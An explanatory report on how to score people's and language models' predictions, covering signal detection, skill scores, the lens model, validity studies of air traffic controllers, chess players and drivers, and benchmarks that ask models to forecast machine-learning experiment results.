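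McGuinness compares two participants in a military exercise. The first accepted 80% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones, while the second accepted 90% of the true statements and 75% of the false ones. The first participant's sensitivity is about 2.0 and the second's is only about 0.6, although the second would look better informed if only hits were counted.

The exercise took place in February 2003, with 58 people in five countries planning a response to a fictional crisis. They were given five statements to judge every two hours, and 45 of them had judged at least 100 statements by the end of two weeks. One national team had a hit rate of 81%, compared with an average of 68% for the others, but also the highest false alarm rate, at 45%. Its sensitivity was about the same as the other teams', so its higher hit rate came from answering "true" more readily, not from being better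 informed.

The confidence ratings were harder to interpret. McGuinness's paper reports that all five teams were underconfident, and that the team with the most hits was the worst calibrated, with confidence 26 points below its accuracy. The accompanying slides report that all five were overconfident, and that the same team was the best calibrated, with confidence 7 points above its accuracy. The results apparently differ because McGuinness converted the ratings into percentages in two ways. The middle rating becomes 50% on a scale from 0% to 100%, but 75% on a scale from 50% to 100%. The second conversion is easier to defend because a pure guess between true and false is right half the time. But none of the participants gave a percentage, so it is unclear from the data whether they were overconfident.

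Asking for percentages avoids this problem, but people may judge their own confidence less well on a continuous scale. McGuinness cites an experiment by Tunney and Shanks (2003) in which people did better with two options than on such a scale. Offering a few fixed percentages might be a reasonable compromise.

Another warning in the slides is that true-or-false statements can't be used for future possibilities, because they need an objective answer. That applies if the experimenter has to mark the answer on the spot, but not if the answer key comes from a copy of the simulation. One of McGuinness's precautions is particularly useful for statements about the future. People who knew nothing about the scenario judged how likely each statement was from its wording alone, and the team rewrote those that gave the answer away.

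### Improvement on a simple forecast

An average error of eight minutes is excellent for some predictions and terrible for others. Meteorologists therefore also measure skill, which JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by an international working group, defines as accuracy relative to a reference forecast such as random chance. The skill score is the share of the reference forecast's error that the tested forecaster removes:

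skill score = 1 − (forecaster's mean squared error ÷ reference forecast's mean squared error).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who only matches the reference scores 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. The score depends heavily on the reference. Suppose a supervisor's mean squared error is 50, while always predicting the long-run average gives an error of 100 and always predicting no change gives an error of 40. The supervisor scores 0.5 against the average but −0.25 against "no change". *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* reports that a weighted combination of the two simple forecasts is more accurate than either alone, and that this had been known for decades with little effect on practice.

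Kirlik and Strauss (2003), in *A Systems Perspective on Situation Awareness I*, a technical report for the US Navy, brought the skill score into research on situation awareness. Their reference forecast is the average outcome. They also adopted a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1988, which divides the score into three parts:

SS = r² − (r − sY/sO)² − ((mean Y − mean O)/sO)²

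Here SS is the skill score, Y stands for the judgments, O stands for the outcomes, and r is the correlation between them. The standard deviations sY and sO measure how widely the judgments and outcomes vary.

Suppose a supervisor predicts, many times over several weeks, how many aircraft will land at a busy airport in the next hour. The predictions average 54 with a standard deviation of 12, the actual numbers average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation is 0.8. The skill score is then

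0.8² − (0.8 − 1.2)² − (4/10)² = 0.64 − 0.16 − 0.16 = 0.32.

The supervisor removes about a third of the squared error that would come from predicting 50 every time.

The 0.64 is the supervisor's potential skill, the score they would get if their predictions kept the same correlation with the traffic but had no other faults. Correlation doesn't measure those other faults. Kirlik and Strauss show two sets of judged distances for the same aircraft, one averaging 11 miles and the other 80, and both correlate perfectly with the true distances.

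The first 0.16 is a penalty for exaggeration, which Kirlik and Strauss call regression bias. Because the supervisor's correlation is only 0.8, their predictions should vary less than the landings do, with a standard deviation of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Their actual standard deviation is 12, so they predict too many landings for busy hours and too few for quiet ones. Over-projecting trends could produce this pattern. Predictions that vary too little would lower the score in the same way.

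The second 0.16 is a penalty for guessing too high on average, which Kirlik and Strauss call base-rate bias. The supervisor's predictions are four landings too high overall.

Both biases are easy to correct in principle. Someone who receives the supervisor's predictions can subtract 54 from each, shrink the difference by a third, and add 50. A prediction of 66 becomes 58. With the same correlation, the corrected predictions would have a skill score of 0.64. The correction needs testing on new predictions, because it will always look good on the ones used to derive it. Another supervisor might also score 0.32 with no bias but a correlation of only 0.57. This kind of adjustment wouldn't help that supervisor, who would need better knowledge or better information.

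The formula also shows why the timid controller in the earlier example had a skill score of exactly zero. Its correlation was 1, but its probabilities varied far too little, which subtracts 0.64, and their average was too high, which subtracts the remaining 0.36.

The skill score has two drawbacks. Because it squares the errors, one prediction that is off by 30 landings counts as much as nine that are off by 10. It also depends on how much the outcomes vary. If the number of landings had a standard deviation of only 2, guessing four too high would lower the score by 4 points instead of 0.16. Skill scores from an eventful week and a quiet one are therefore not comparable, even for the same supervisor.

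### Separating the supervisor from the situation

The correlation of 0.8 may fall short of 1 because the supervisor misjudges the traffic, or because nobody could do better with the same display. Kirlik and Strauss separate these possibilities with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to describe judgments about things that people can't observe directly. In the model, a person sees only cues, such as numbers on a display. The cues differ in how informative they are about the outcome and in how heavily the person relies on them.

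The analyst fits two statistical models to the same cues, one predicting the outcome, here the number of landings, and the other predicting the supervisor's judgment. The weights in the models show how much each cue should count and how much the supervisor actually counts it. Comparing the models with each other and with the data gives a set of factors whose product is approximately the correlation between judgment and outcome. The values in this table are invented for the airport supervisor.

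| Factor | How the analyst calculates it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability of the environment | Correlation between the outcome and the best prediction from all the sensor data | 0.95 |
| Quality of the information shown | Share of that correlation that remains when the prediction uses only the displayed cues | 0.95 |
| Match between judge and environment | Correlation between the outcomes and the judgments that the two models predict | 0.95 |
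| Consistency of the judge | Correlation between the supervisor's actual judgments and those the model predicts | 0.93 |

The product is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.93, or about 0.80, so the potential skill is only 0.64 even though each of the four factors is at least 0.93.

Each factor suggests a different remedy. Sudden fog makes landings less predictable, and better sensors may or may not help. If a display lists scheduled departures when the system holds the actual ones, a designer could change it to show those instead. A supervisor who gives too little weight to headwinds needs training. One who makes different predictions from the same cues on different days may be tired or overloaded.

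The first two factors limit how high the supervisor can score. Even if the supervisor weighted every cue correctly and consistently, the correlation would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the skill score would be about 0.81. That makes 0.81 a fairer benchmark than 1 for the supervisor's 0.64.

Kirlik and Strauss also divide consistency into how reliably a person takes in the displayed cues and how reliably they turn those cues into a judgment. An experimenter who pairs each projection question with questions about current facts has data on both steps.

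The full equation also has a term for anything the judgments and outcomes share that the two models miss. Kirlik and Strauss leave it out because it is usually small, but omitting it may not be safe with experts. Suppose an experienced supervisor knows that wind delays landings only when the airport is busy, and adjusts for it only then. The usual models give wind the same weight at all times, so they would count the adjustment as inconsistency. Rule-based models can represent such habits, but only if the analyst already suspects them.

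### The coin in the locked room

Kirlik and Strauss use a coin toss to show that a low score isn't necessarily the supervisor's fault. If someone tosses a coin in a locked room, a person outside can call it correctly only half the time on average, regardless of training or effort. If the coin lands in front of the person, they can be right every time. If it lands some distance away, their score depends on their eyesight and improves as they walk closer.

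Before blaming a supervisor for predicting badly, the experimenter should find out how well anyone could have predicted from the same information. If the question is whether a coin tossed in a locked room landed heads, the best possible answer is 50%, which is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A supervisor who answers 50% to every question out of ignorance gets the same score. The experimenter can distinguish that supervisor from one who uses the available information well only by including questions for which better information is available.

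Estimates of the ceiling can be wrong, though. An analyst who omits a useful cue will underestimate how predictable the outcome is. For example, a supervisor might predict delays partly from the tone of a pilot's voice, which no sensor records. If a supervisor keeps beating the estimated ceiling on new questions, the estimate is too low.

### How many answers a score needs

McGuinness lists the number of statements a test needs as an unsolved issue, but simple statistics can answer part of it. The table shows the range that would contain about 95% of a person's test results if their ability didn't change. The Brier scores are for someone who says 70% every time, when 70% is the correct probability. The sensitivity scores are for a test in which half the statements are true.

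| Score, with the person's long-run value | 20 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct (70%) | 50% to 90% | 61% to 79% |
| Average Brier score (0.21) | 0.13 to 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| Sensitivity (1.2) | 0.0 to 2.4 | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| Correlation (0.80) | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

Twenty questions are too few to grade one person. In SAGAT studies, 30 to 60 answers to each question have usually been enough to compare one display with another, but those answers can come from several people. Even with 100 statements per participant, sensitivity scores in McGuinness's exercise were uncertain by about half a point either way. The scores ranged from below 0.5 to above 2.0, so the best and worst participants probably did differ, but a ranking of those in between would mean little.

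Some scores depend mostly or entirely on a small part of the data. If 10 out of 100 questions concern real conflicts, the hit rate depends only on those 10 answers. The logarithmic score can depend mostly on even fewer. For someone who says 99% and is right 99% of the time, the 1% of answers that are wrong contribute about four-fifths of the long-run average score. In a test of 50 questions, this person has a 61% chance of getting none wrong, which would make them look much better than they are.

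Among the simpler measures, calibration needs the most answers because each stated probability has to be checked separately. If a well-calibrated controller says 70% ten times, the event could easily happen anywhere from five to nine times. A hundred answers at each of five probabilities would give a fairly clear picture, but that takes 500 questions. McGuinness describes a measure that needs fewer answers, which is average confidence minus the proportion of correct answers. It pools all the answers, so overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones can cancel out.

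These figures also assume that the answers are independent. Answers to five questions asked during the same freeze are not, because a controller who has misread one aircraft's altitude may get several of them wrong. Spreading the same number of questions over more freezes would give a more stable score.

The lens model needs even more data. With 20 predictions and five cues unrelated to the outcome, the analyst's model will appear to explain about 26% of the variation by chance. With 200 predictions, that falls to about 2.5%. Kirlik and Strauss accept that few field studies can collect so much data. They add that people should be just as wary of any other method meant to identify why someone's awareness was good or bad when data are sparse.

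## Whether projection scores track skill in air traffic control, chess and driving

A projection score can be precise and still be unrelated to how well someone does the job. To check whether the two are related, researchers need a measure of skill that doesn't come from the test. They have used air traffic controllers' unfinished work, chess players' strength and drivers' experience. In all three fields, better performers tend to predict better, but it is less clear how much of this is due to projection.

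### Unfinished work in air traffic control

In the experiment by Durso and colleagues, twelve instructors with an average of almost 19 years in air traffic control each worked five simulated 30-minute scenarios. Two scenarios contained planted errors, such as a pilot repeating an instruction incorrectly, and the experimenters recorded whether the instructors noticed them. In the other three, the instructors rated their own awareness once, answered SAGAT questions once (with the simulation frozen) and answered SPAM questions once (with the displays on). SAGAT and SPAM each had three questions about the present and three about the future.

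An expert measured each controller's performance in two ways. While watching the controller, the expert counted how many of 27 aspects of their work were less than satisfactory. When the scenario stopped, the expert counted the control actions still needed to get every aircraft out of the sector. Fewer remaining actions meant the controller had moved traffic more efficiently. The correlations between the two measures in four scenarios ranged from −0.47 to only 0.14, although both count shortcomings and should rise together if they reflect the same skill.

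Durso and colleagues then used stepwise regression to find which scores predicted performance. In this method, a computer picks predictors from a list one at a time and keeps those that improve the prediction enough. The list included the question scores and the controllers' ratings of their own workload. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a relationship at least as strong as the observed one if no relationship existed.

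| Method | Performance measure | What went with better performance | Variation explained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | Expert's evaluation | More correct answers about the future | 14% | below 0.13 |
| SAGAT | Remaining actions | More correct answers about the future and fewer about the present | 74% | below 0.004 |
| SPAM | Expert's evaluation | More correct answers about the present, and higher mental demand | 53% | below 0.02 |
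| SPAM | Remaining actions | Faster answers about the future | 13% | below 0.14 |

The most surprising result is that the model explained 74% of the variation. The model also includes the controllers' ratings of effort, but the direction described in the paper's text contradicts the sign of its coefficient for effort. The other coefficients are −0.1513 for questions about the future and +0.2365 for questions about the present. They are probably per percentage point, since standardized coefficients that small couldn't explain 74% of the variation. If so, each additional correct answer out of three was associated with about five fewer remaining actions for questions about the future and about eight more for questions about the present. The four controllers who did well only on questions about the present had an average of 24 actions remaining, and the two who did well only on questions about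 the future had an average of 8.

Durso and colleagues suggest that some controllers attend to the present at the expense of the future. How controllers work could also affect how well they predict. A controller who gives instructions early has less left to do at the end, and finds the future easier to predict because their instructions have already determined much of it.

Controllers who did better on SPAM questions about the present received better evaluations from the expert. Those who answered more SAGAT questions about the present correctly also caught more of the planted errors when they worked with an assistant, although this explained only 20% of the variation. Scores on the future questions didn't predict who would catch errors.

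Twelve participants are too few to support firm conclusions. Durso and colleagues also added predictors to their models at p-values up to 0.15, rather than the usual 0.05. For SAGAT, the software selected from two question scores and six workload ratings. If eight independent predictors had no real connection with performance, at least one would still be added about 73% of the time. The true figure is somewhat lower because four of the workload ratings were nearly interchangeable. The percentages in the table are adjusted for the number of predictors in the final model, but not for those tried and rejected.

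The comparison between 24 and 8 remaining actions is even weaker. Two correct answers out of three counted as doing well, so if all twelve controllers had guessed every answer, about three would have done well only on questions about the present and about three only on questions about the future. The actual groups of four and two are therefore not evidence that controllers have different styles.

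The scenarios also differed. One had 26 aircraft and the other two had 20, and each controller answered SAGAT questions in only one of them. A scenario with easy questions about the present and a lot of work left at the end could produce the same pattern even if the controllers were equally skilled. Durso and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors may reflect differences between scenarios as well as between people.

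Higher projection scores were associated with better performance in all three models that included them. But two of the three associations were not statistically significant, and all three came from the same twelve people.

### Masters and intermediate players

Chess has a better outside measure of skill, because players' results against each other show how strong they are. In an earlier pilot study, published in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), Durso and colleagues asked chess players about the current position and the future of the game. Questions about the current position separated novices from the better players, but only questions about the future separated intermediate players from masters.

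One likely reason is that players find it easy to read a position well before they become masters. Questions about the present can't rank people who can all answer them, even though the knowledge is essential. Similarly, controllers tested with SPAM got most questions about the present right with the displays in view. Projection questions may therefore be most useful for comparing people who are already competent.

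It is not surprising that masters do better on such questions, because choosing a good chess move largely consists of working out what will follow from it. The test and the game require nearly the same skill. The link may be weaker in jobs where a person can succeed by reacting quickly or following a procedure. This pilot study also needs repeating with more players.

### What happens next on the road

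Since 2002, learner drivers in Britain have had to pass a test in which they watch films of traffic and press a button when they see a hazard developing. An earlier press within a scoring window earns more points. But an early press doesn't always mean the driver foresaw the hazard, because some people are quicker to call things hazardous and some may press for an unrelated reason.

*Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers* (Crundall, 2016) used a different test, in which the film cuts to a black screen just before the hazard occurs. The viewer then says what the source of the hazard was, where it was and what happens next. Each answer earns up to two points. Some films contain no hazard, which discourages guessing.

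| Experiment | Drivers per group | Average years since driving test (novice, experienced) | Novice score | Experienced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2.1, 3.7 | 54.1% | 77.8% |
| 2 | 21 | 1.8, 6.4 | 69.5% | 79.9% |
| 3 | 15 | 0.9, 3.4 | 59.6% | 81.6% |

The experienced drivers scored clearly higher in every experiment. However, the second experiment had the largest difference in experience and the smallest difference in scores, perhaps because the experiments used different selections of films. All the participants were students, and most of the "experienced" ones had been driving for only a few years. The results therefore show that the test can distinguish beginners from slightly more experienced drivers, but not whether it can distinguish good drivers from excellent ones.

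In the second experiment, Crundall also varied when the film stopped. Drivers scored 88.1% when it stopped immediately before the hazard, 79.1% when it stopped about 0.8 seconds earlier and 56.9% at about 1.25 seconds earlier. The experienced drivers' lead did not change significantly. These horizons are much shorter than an air traffic controller's five minutes, but they could still matter, because a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 17 meters in 1.25 seconds.

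The third experiment comes closest to isolating projection. In half of the films with hazards, the source was visible beforehand, such as a pedestrian on the pavement who was about to step into the road. In the other half, the source was hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van. Experienced drivers predicted both kinds about equally well. Novices did only slightly worse than experienced drivers on the visible hazards but much worse on the hidden ones. To predict a hidden hazard, the viewer has to know, for example, that vans can hide people. A novice who lacks that knowledge has the incomplete mental model that Endsley lists as a cause of projection errors.

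Perception could still explain much of the gap. In an earlier experiment that Crundall cites, the film froze on its last frame instead of going black, and the test didn't separate experienced from inexperienced drivers. If novices can predict the hazard when they have time to study the picture, they may do worse when the screen goes black because they were looking at the wrong part of the road. But where a driver looks can depend on projection, because someone who expects a pedestrian to emerge from behind a van will watch the edge of the van. Crundall didn't track eye movements, so the experiments can't show whether looking in the wrong place caused the poor predictions or resulted from them. The scores also combine answers to all three questions, and viewers can partly answer two of them, what the hazard was and where it was, from what they saw.

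The prediction test seems more dependable than the button test. Ventsislavova, Crundall and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests*, used the same films for both tests with more than 300 drivers in China, Spain and the UK. Some drivers pressed a button, while others saw the films cut short and predicted what would happen next. The button test did not separate experienced from inexperienced drivers, and British drivers reported more hazards than Chinese drivers. In the prediction test, experienced drivers did better and nationality made no difference. This is probably because drivers in different countries differ in what they consider hazardous, which affects when they press a button but not whether they can predict what happens next.

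Spoken answers are slow to mark, but the test also works with multiple-choice answers. *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?* reports differences by driving experience among 143 people who took a multiple-choice version. The choice of films matters more than the answer format. Ventsislavova and colleagues describe an earlier study of British and Malaysian drivers in which a prediction test separated novices from experienced drivers only when the films came from Britain. Some events on Malaysian roads, such as a motorcycle suddenly cutting in from behind, give viewers no advance clues.

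Years of driving are also an imperfect measure of skill. Crash records would be a better one, and more evidence links them to the button test than to the prediction test. Ventsislavova and colleagues cite a few studies in which scores on button tests predicted later crashes, and one that linked the British test's introduction to a 17.4% fall in certain collisions. Their own study and Crundall's compare drivers by experience, so neither shows that people who predict well from film clips later have fewer crashes.

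### The dispute over Endsley's meta-analysis

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) combined 243 studies and compared how often each method detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, such as one between two displays. Endsley called this rate sensitivity, but it is unrelated to the signal detection measure of the same name. It was 94% for SAGAT, 64% for SPAM and 73% for other questions that people answer while the task continues. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines the findings of 14 systematic reviews, explains that the 94% comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended. Across all 152 SAGAT studies with relevant data, the figure was 85.5%.

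Because a method that compares displays well can still be poor at identifying skilled people, Endsley also examined whether awareness scores predicted performance. SAGAT and SPAM did about equally well. The scores were predictive in 89% of the studies, with an average correlation of 0.46.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object to how Endsley calculated these figures. Endsley gave a paper the top score for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was positive and statistically significant, regardless of how many others weren't, and averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so. In a typical paper with 24 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be included, so the method guarantees a fairly high average.

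Bakdash and colleagues re-examined 38 of the 46 papers that Endsley had used for this part of the analysis, and included all 241 correlations they reported in detail. The average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29, which lowers the share of variation in performance explained from about 21% to about 8%. They also calculated that if the true correlation is 0.29, a paper with 24 participants and three correlations has a 79% chance of at least one significant result. Most papers would then count as fully predictive even though most individual correlations would not be significant.

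Even 0.29 may be too high, because Bakdash and colleagues couldn't include 139 further results that fourteen of the papers mentioned without giving details. Those results were usually left out because they weren't significant. But the analysis covers only papers that Endsley had selected, so it isn't an independent survey of the evidence.

Endsley justified leaving results out by arguing that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, repeat this argument in a reply to other critics who had cited Bakdash and colleagues. They say the critics' analysis ignores the logical links between particular aspects of awareness and particular aspects of performance, and they restate the 89% and the 0.46. They don't address the objection to selecting results by significance.

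They have a point about relevance. In the experiment by Durso and colleagues, answers about the present and the future had opposite relationships with the number of remaining actions, so averaging the two would hide both. But researchers have to decide which links are relevant before they see the results. If they count a link as relevant only when it is significant, no data could show that awareness fails to predict performance. Bakdash and colleagues are therefore right about the statistics, and 0.29 is the better estimate. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, also finds a moderate positive relationship between awareness and task performance.

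### Evidence for projection alone

None of these averages separates projection from the other levels of awareness. Endsley counted a paper as predictive if any awareness score predicted any measure of performance, so a paper would count even if only its questions about the present predicted performance. *Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as the current best practice, but it too reports the validity of whole tests. Neither review shows that the projection questions in a SAGAT test help predict performance.

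The case for projection questions therefore depends mainly on the studies of controllers, chess players and drivers. The driving experiments give good evidence that these questions can separate beginners from more experienced drivers. The chess study suggests that they can also separate competent players from excellent ones, which questions about the present may fail to do. There is little evidence that a person's score predicts how well they will later do the job, which an employer would need to know before using scores to choose supervisors.

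Larger studies could settle whether projection scores track performance. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study needs about 90 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. With twelve participants, the observed correlation could easily be anywhere between −0.34 and 0.74. Showing that questions about the future predict performance better when added to questions about the present would probably take even more participants, and researchers would have to state in advance which questions should predict which outcomes.

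## Turning machine-learning experiments and training runs into prediction tests

One of the worst problems with prediction questions about air traffic is that a controller who foresees a conflict will prevent it. Machine-learning experiments avoid this problem because a researcher who foresees a disappointing score can do little about it except cancel the run. The tester can usually just wait and compare the forecast with the result. It is harder to decide exactly what the forecast is about, what the forecaster may know, and how much of the result was luck.

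Most tests of this kind so far have used language models as the forecasters. Developers hope to save computing time by using models to predict which experiments will fail. People could answer the same questions, and writing questions for them would raise the same problems.

### Four kinds of question

The simplest question is which of two methods will do better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took 1,585 pairs of methods from published papers. For one pair, the forecaster reads about two ways of tricking a language model into breaking its rules and predicts which will succeed more often on three benchmarks. The correct answer is the method that does better on more of the benchmarks. Wen and colleagues compared methods only within the same paper, because settings differ between papers, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer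 than three benchmarks.

Even these questions needed four rounds of checking, over which the share of wrong answers in the key fell from 11% to 2.5%. The most common mistake was about whether a higher or lower score is better, since a high attack success rate is good in a paper about attacking models and bad in a paper about defending them. The majority rule also doesn't account for the size of each win, so a method that wins three benchmarks by a tenth of a point and loses two by ten points counts as the better one.

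Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, made 18,438 pairs from 895 programs that AI agents had written for 26 tasks. The best model picked the better program 61.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a rule that always picks the more complex one. Each program appears in about 41 pairs, so misjudging one program can make dozens of answers wrong. They also discarded ambiguous pairs, which makes the answer key more reliable but excludes the kind of close choices that researchers regularly face.

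Choosing the best of a long list is closer to what a research team does. When the model ranked many programs, its top choice was the best one 31.1% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with 61.5%, because guessing also does worse on a long list, but the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was only about 0.23.

A tester has to ask for a number to learn how large an effect the forecaster expects. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models what score a program would reach after a described change. The 269 changes covered eight tasks, from identifying dog breeds to predicting taxi fares. Errors in dollars aren't comparable with errors in classification, so they divided each change in score by the standard deviation of all the score changes on that task.

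The best model got the direction right for 82% of the changes. The squared correlation between its predicted and actual changes (R², the potential skill in the formula from weather forecasting) was 0.49, and the worst model's was 0.13. Results also varied by task, with the same model reaching 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on classifying dog breeds.

Bansal and colleagues probably misread their results when they conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. They base this on the best model's predictions, which rose by only 0.61 for each unit of actual change. But imperfect predictions should vary less than the results, as with the supervisor who predicted landings, and if they vary by the right amount, this slope equals R². All five models have slopes slightly above their R² (0.61 against 0.49 for the best, 0.21 against 0.13 for the worst), so their predictions are,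 if anything, too extreme for their accuracy. When the best model predicts an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averages about 0.8 standard deviations.

Tolerance bands have the same drawbacks here as with altitudes. *MLE-World* (2026) counts a predicted score as right if it is within 5% of the true score. If nearly every program for a task scores between 0.93 and 0.97, someone who always answers 0.95 will nearly always be right. The paper's comparison of its forecaster with guesses based on the task alone is therefore important.

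The tester can also ask whether training will produce some behavior, such as flattering the user. The tester must then set a threshold for how much of a change counts, which takes more work than it may seem to, as the misbehavior benchmark described below illustrates.

Open questions, such as "what will happen to the model's answers, and why?", let forecasters mention things the tester hadn't thought of. Someone then has to grade the answers, usually with a rubric, which lists the points a good answer contains. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, with up to ten rubric points for each open question. Models generally did best on multiple choice, worse on open questions and worst on numbers, so a score of 25% is hard to interpret without knowing the question format. Producing the questions took 7,380 hours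 of expert time and cost $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per question.

### Vague descriptions

In an earlier example, a team removed repeated passages from its training text. No one can score the question "Will removing the repeats improve the model?" because it leaves open whether the team removes exact copies or near copies, whether training stays the same length or gets shorter, and whether the test covers mathematics or something else. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) uses an AI screener to reject questions that contain phrases like "improve performance" without a measurable criterion.

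Researchers leave such gaps more often than they probably realize. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), people and models directed research by describing experiments in words, with the same coding agent carrying them out for everyone. A monitoring model rejected descriptions that would have forced the agent to make research decisions itself. It rejected about one proposal in nine in the best human attempts, compared with one in 45 for the strongest model. Across all human attempts, three-quarters of the rejections were for leaving out too much. People improved quickly, and their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten.

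Some vagueness in an idea's description makes little difference to the result. Bansal and colleagues had two models each carry out the same 66 ideas, and the results differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation in 58 cases, including 25 where they were identical. The large differences came mostly from ideas that left a real choice open, such as which extra data to use, or from one model's version failing. In one kind of failure, a model set its own time limit and stopped training too early.

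The question should also specify whether it is about one run or the average of several. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) instructs its forecasters to predict the median outcome of a single specified run and tells them that this isn't an average across seeds. The best prediction may well be the same for both, but a single run will differ from the average by chance, which will worsen the forecaster's score.

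A better version of the team's question might be "What percentage of these 500 mathematics problems will the model get right, averaged over five seeds, if we remove exact repeats of 50 words or more from the training text but keep its size the same?" The forecaster should also know that the model trained on the original text averaged 42%.

Writers who don't know the result can't hint at it, but they may ask about something nobody measured. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had models write 14,103 questions from the plans researchers had registered for 39 studies, without access to the finished papers. Most of the questions did not match any single number in those papers. A machine-learning team has an advantage because it can write the question first and then make sure the experiment answers it.

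### What the forecaster may see

A test has leaked if forecasters can find or infer the result without predicting it. The obvious source of leaks is a published paper in a language model's training data. Wen and colleagues made sure that at least one method in every pair was published after June 1, 2024, their model's knowledge cutoff. They restricted its searches to papers from before that date, and had the model that summarized each method leave out the results. Such a test will soon leak, because the next generation of models will have been trained on the papers.

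Unpublished experiments make safer tests because their results are less likely to have leaked into a model's training data. The system built by Wen and colleagues was right 63.6% of the time on 35 unpublished ideas, compared with 77% on published ones. The drop could mean that some published results had leaked or that the unpublished ideas were harder, and 35 ideas are too few to tell.

The choice of experiments can also give answers away. Papers usually report that the new method beat the old ones, so picking the newer method is a good guess even for someone who knows nothing about either. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system did about equally well on pairs in which the older method had won. Bansal and colleagues instead asked the models that proposed changes to make half of them harmful but plausible, and not to hint at which were which. But between 15% and 27%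 of the changes meant to lower the score raised it.

Records of other experiments are the hardest to handle, because they are the most useful evidence and the most likely to reveal the answer. If experiment 13 keeps the change that experiment 12 introduced, the change probably worked. A record showing that a run lasted four minutes instead of forty suggests that it crashed. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* tells forecasters not to infer results from the order of the records, their labels or what is missing from them. Removing such clues is safer, since a person could hardly ignore them on request. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) withheld everything recorded after the tested experiment began. They also removed near-copies of the experiment when the records came from other training setups.

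With those precautions, letting the model read earlier experiments from the same setup raised the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77 across five research setups. In the setup that Wang and colleagues studied most closely, the weakest of 13 models predicted better with these records than the strongest did without them. Comparing two forecasters is therefore of little use unless both have seen the same records.

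Zheng and colleagues gave a model a written analysis of each task's data, and its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 61.3%. When the analysis came from a different task, accuracy was 56.8%. The improvement therefore came from the content of the analysis rather than the extra text.

Human forecasters are most likely to learn about a run's results early from a colleague or from a progress chart on a shared screen. A tester can prevent most of these leaks by recording the forecasts before the run starts.

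### The prediction test in TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn mainly wanted to measure how well models choose experiments, but they also tested how well models predict the results. Their test is a good example because it has both a reference forecast and an estimate of the noise. All the forecasters were models. People had proposed some of the experiments, but nobody asked them to predict the outcomes, so the test doesn't measure how well people would predict them.

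The experiments came from the main part of the study, in which each run was one attempt at a research problem with 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn kept scored experiments that the coding agent had carried out successfully. They removed descriptions that mentioned other experiments, and kept only experiments with at least two scored ones before them in the same run. They then drew 1,173 of these experiments from 120 runs on four problems, with at most ten from any run. The test excludes failed experiments, so it doesn't measure whether a forecaster can predict that an experiment will fail.

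For each experiment, the forecaster read the problem, the description of the experiment, and the descriptions and scores of the earlier experiments in the run. It then predicted the new score.

The four problems have different scoring scales, so Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. Suppose a run's first three scores are 4.10, 3.90 and 3.80, where lower is better. The changes are 0.20 and 0.10, which average 0.15. If the forecaster predicts 3.74 for the next experiment and the result is 3.71, the error is 0.03 and the scaled error is 0.03 ÷ 0.15 = 0.20. A forecast of no change, 3.80, has an error of 0.09 and a scaled error of 0.60.

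They capped each scaled error at 2, because a run whose early scores barely moved could otherwise produce an enormous error. With the cap, a forecaster who misses a collapse by twenty times the usual change gets the same penalty as one who misses by twice the usual change, although a supervisor would care much more about the collapse.

| Forecast | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| The run's last score | 0.608 |
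| The run's best score so far | 0.561 |
| The true average result of each experiment | 0.211 |

If scores kept changing by as much as they had before, predicting the last score would give an error of about 1. The actual error is 0.608, partly because of the cap and probably also because scores change less as a run goes on. Predicting the best score so far gives a lower error, 0.561, presumably because researchers abandon changes that made things worse and go back to the version that worked. A forecaster has to beat 0.561 to show any skill beyond knowing this habit.

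The last row is the noise floor, the error a forecaster would make even knowing the true average outcome. To estimate it, Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments, six from each problem, nine times each with new seeds. The nine scores for each experiment show how far a single result typically falls from the average. If these deviations are normally distributed, a floor of 0.211 means their standard deviation is roughly a quarter of the usual change between experiments.

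The true floor is higher than 0.211, which Jaffe and Sherburn describe as a lower bound because the repeated runs varied the seed but not the coding agent's interpretation of the description. The agent could reasonably have carried out some experiments in more than one way.

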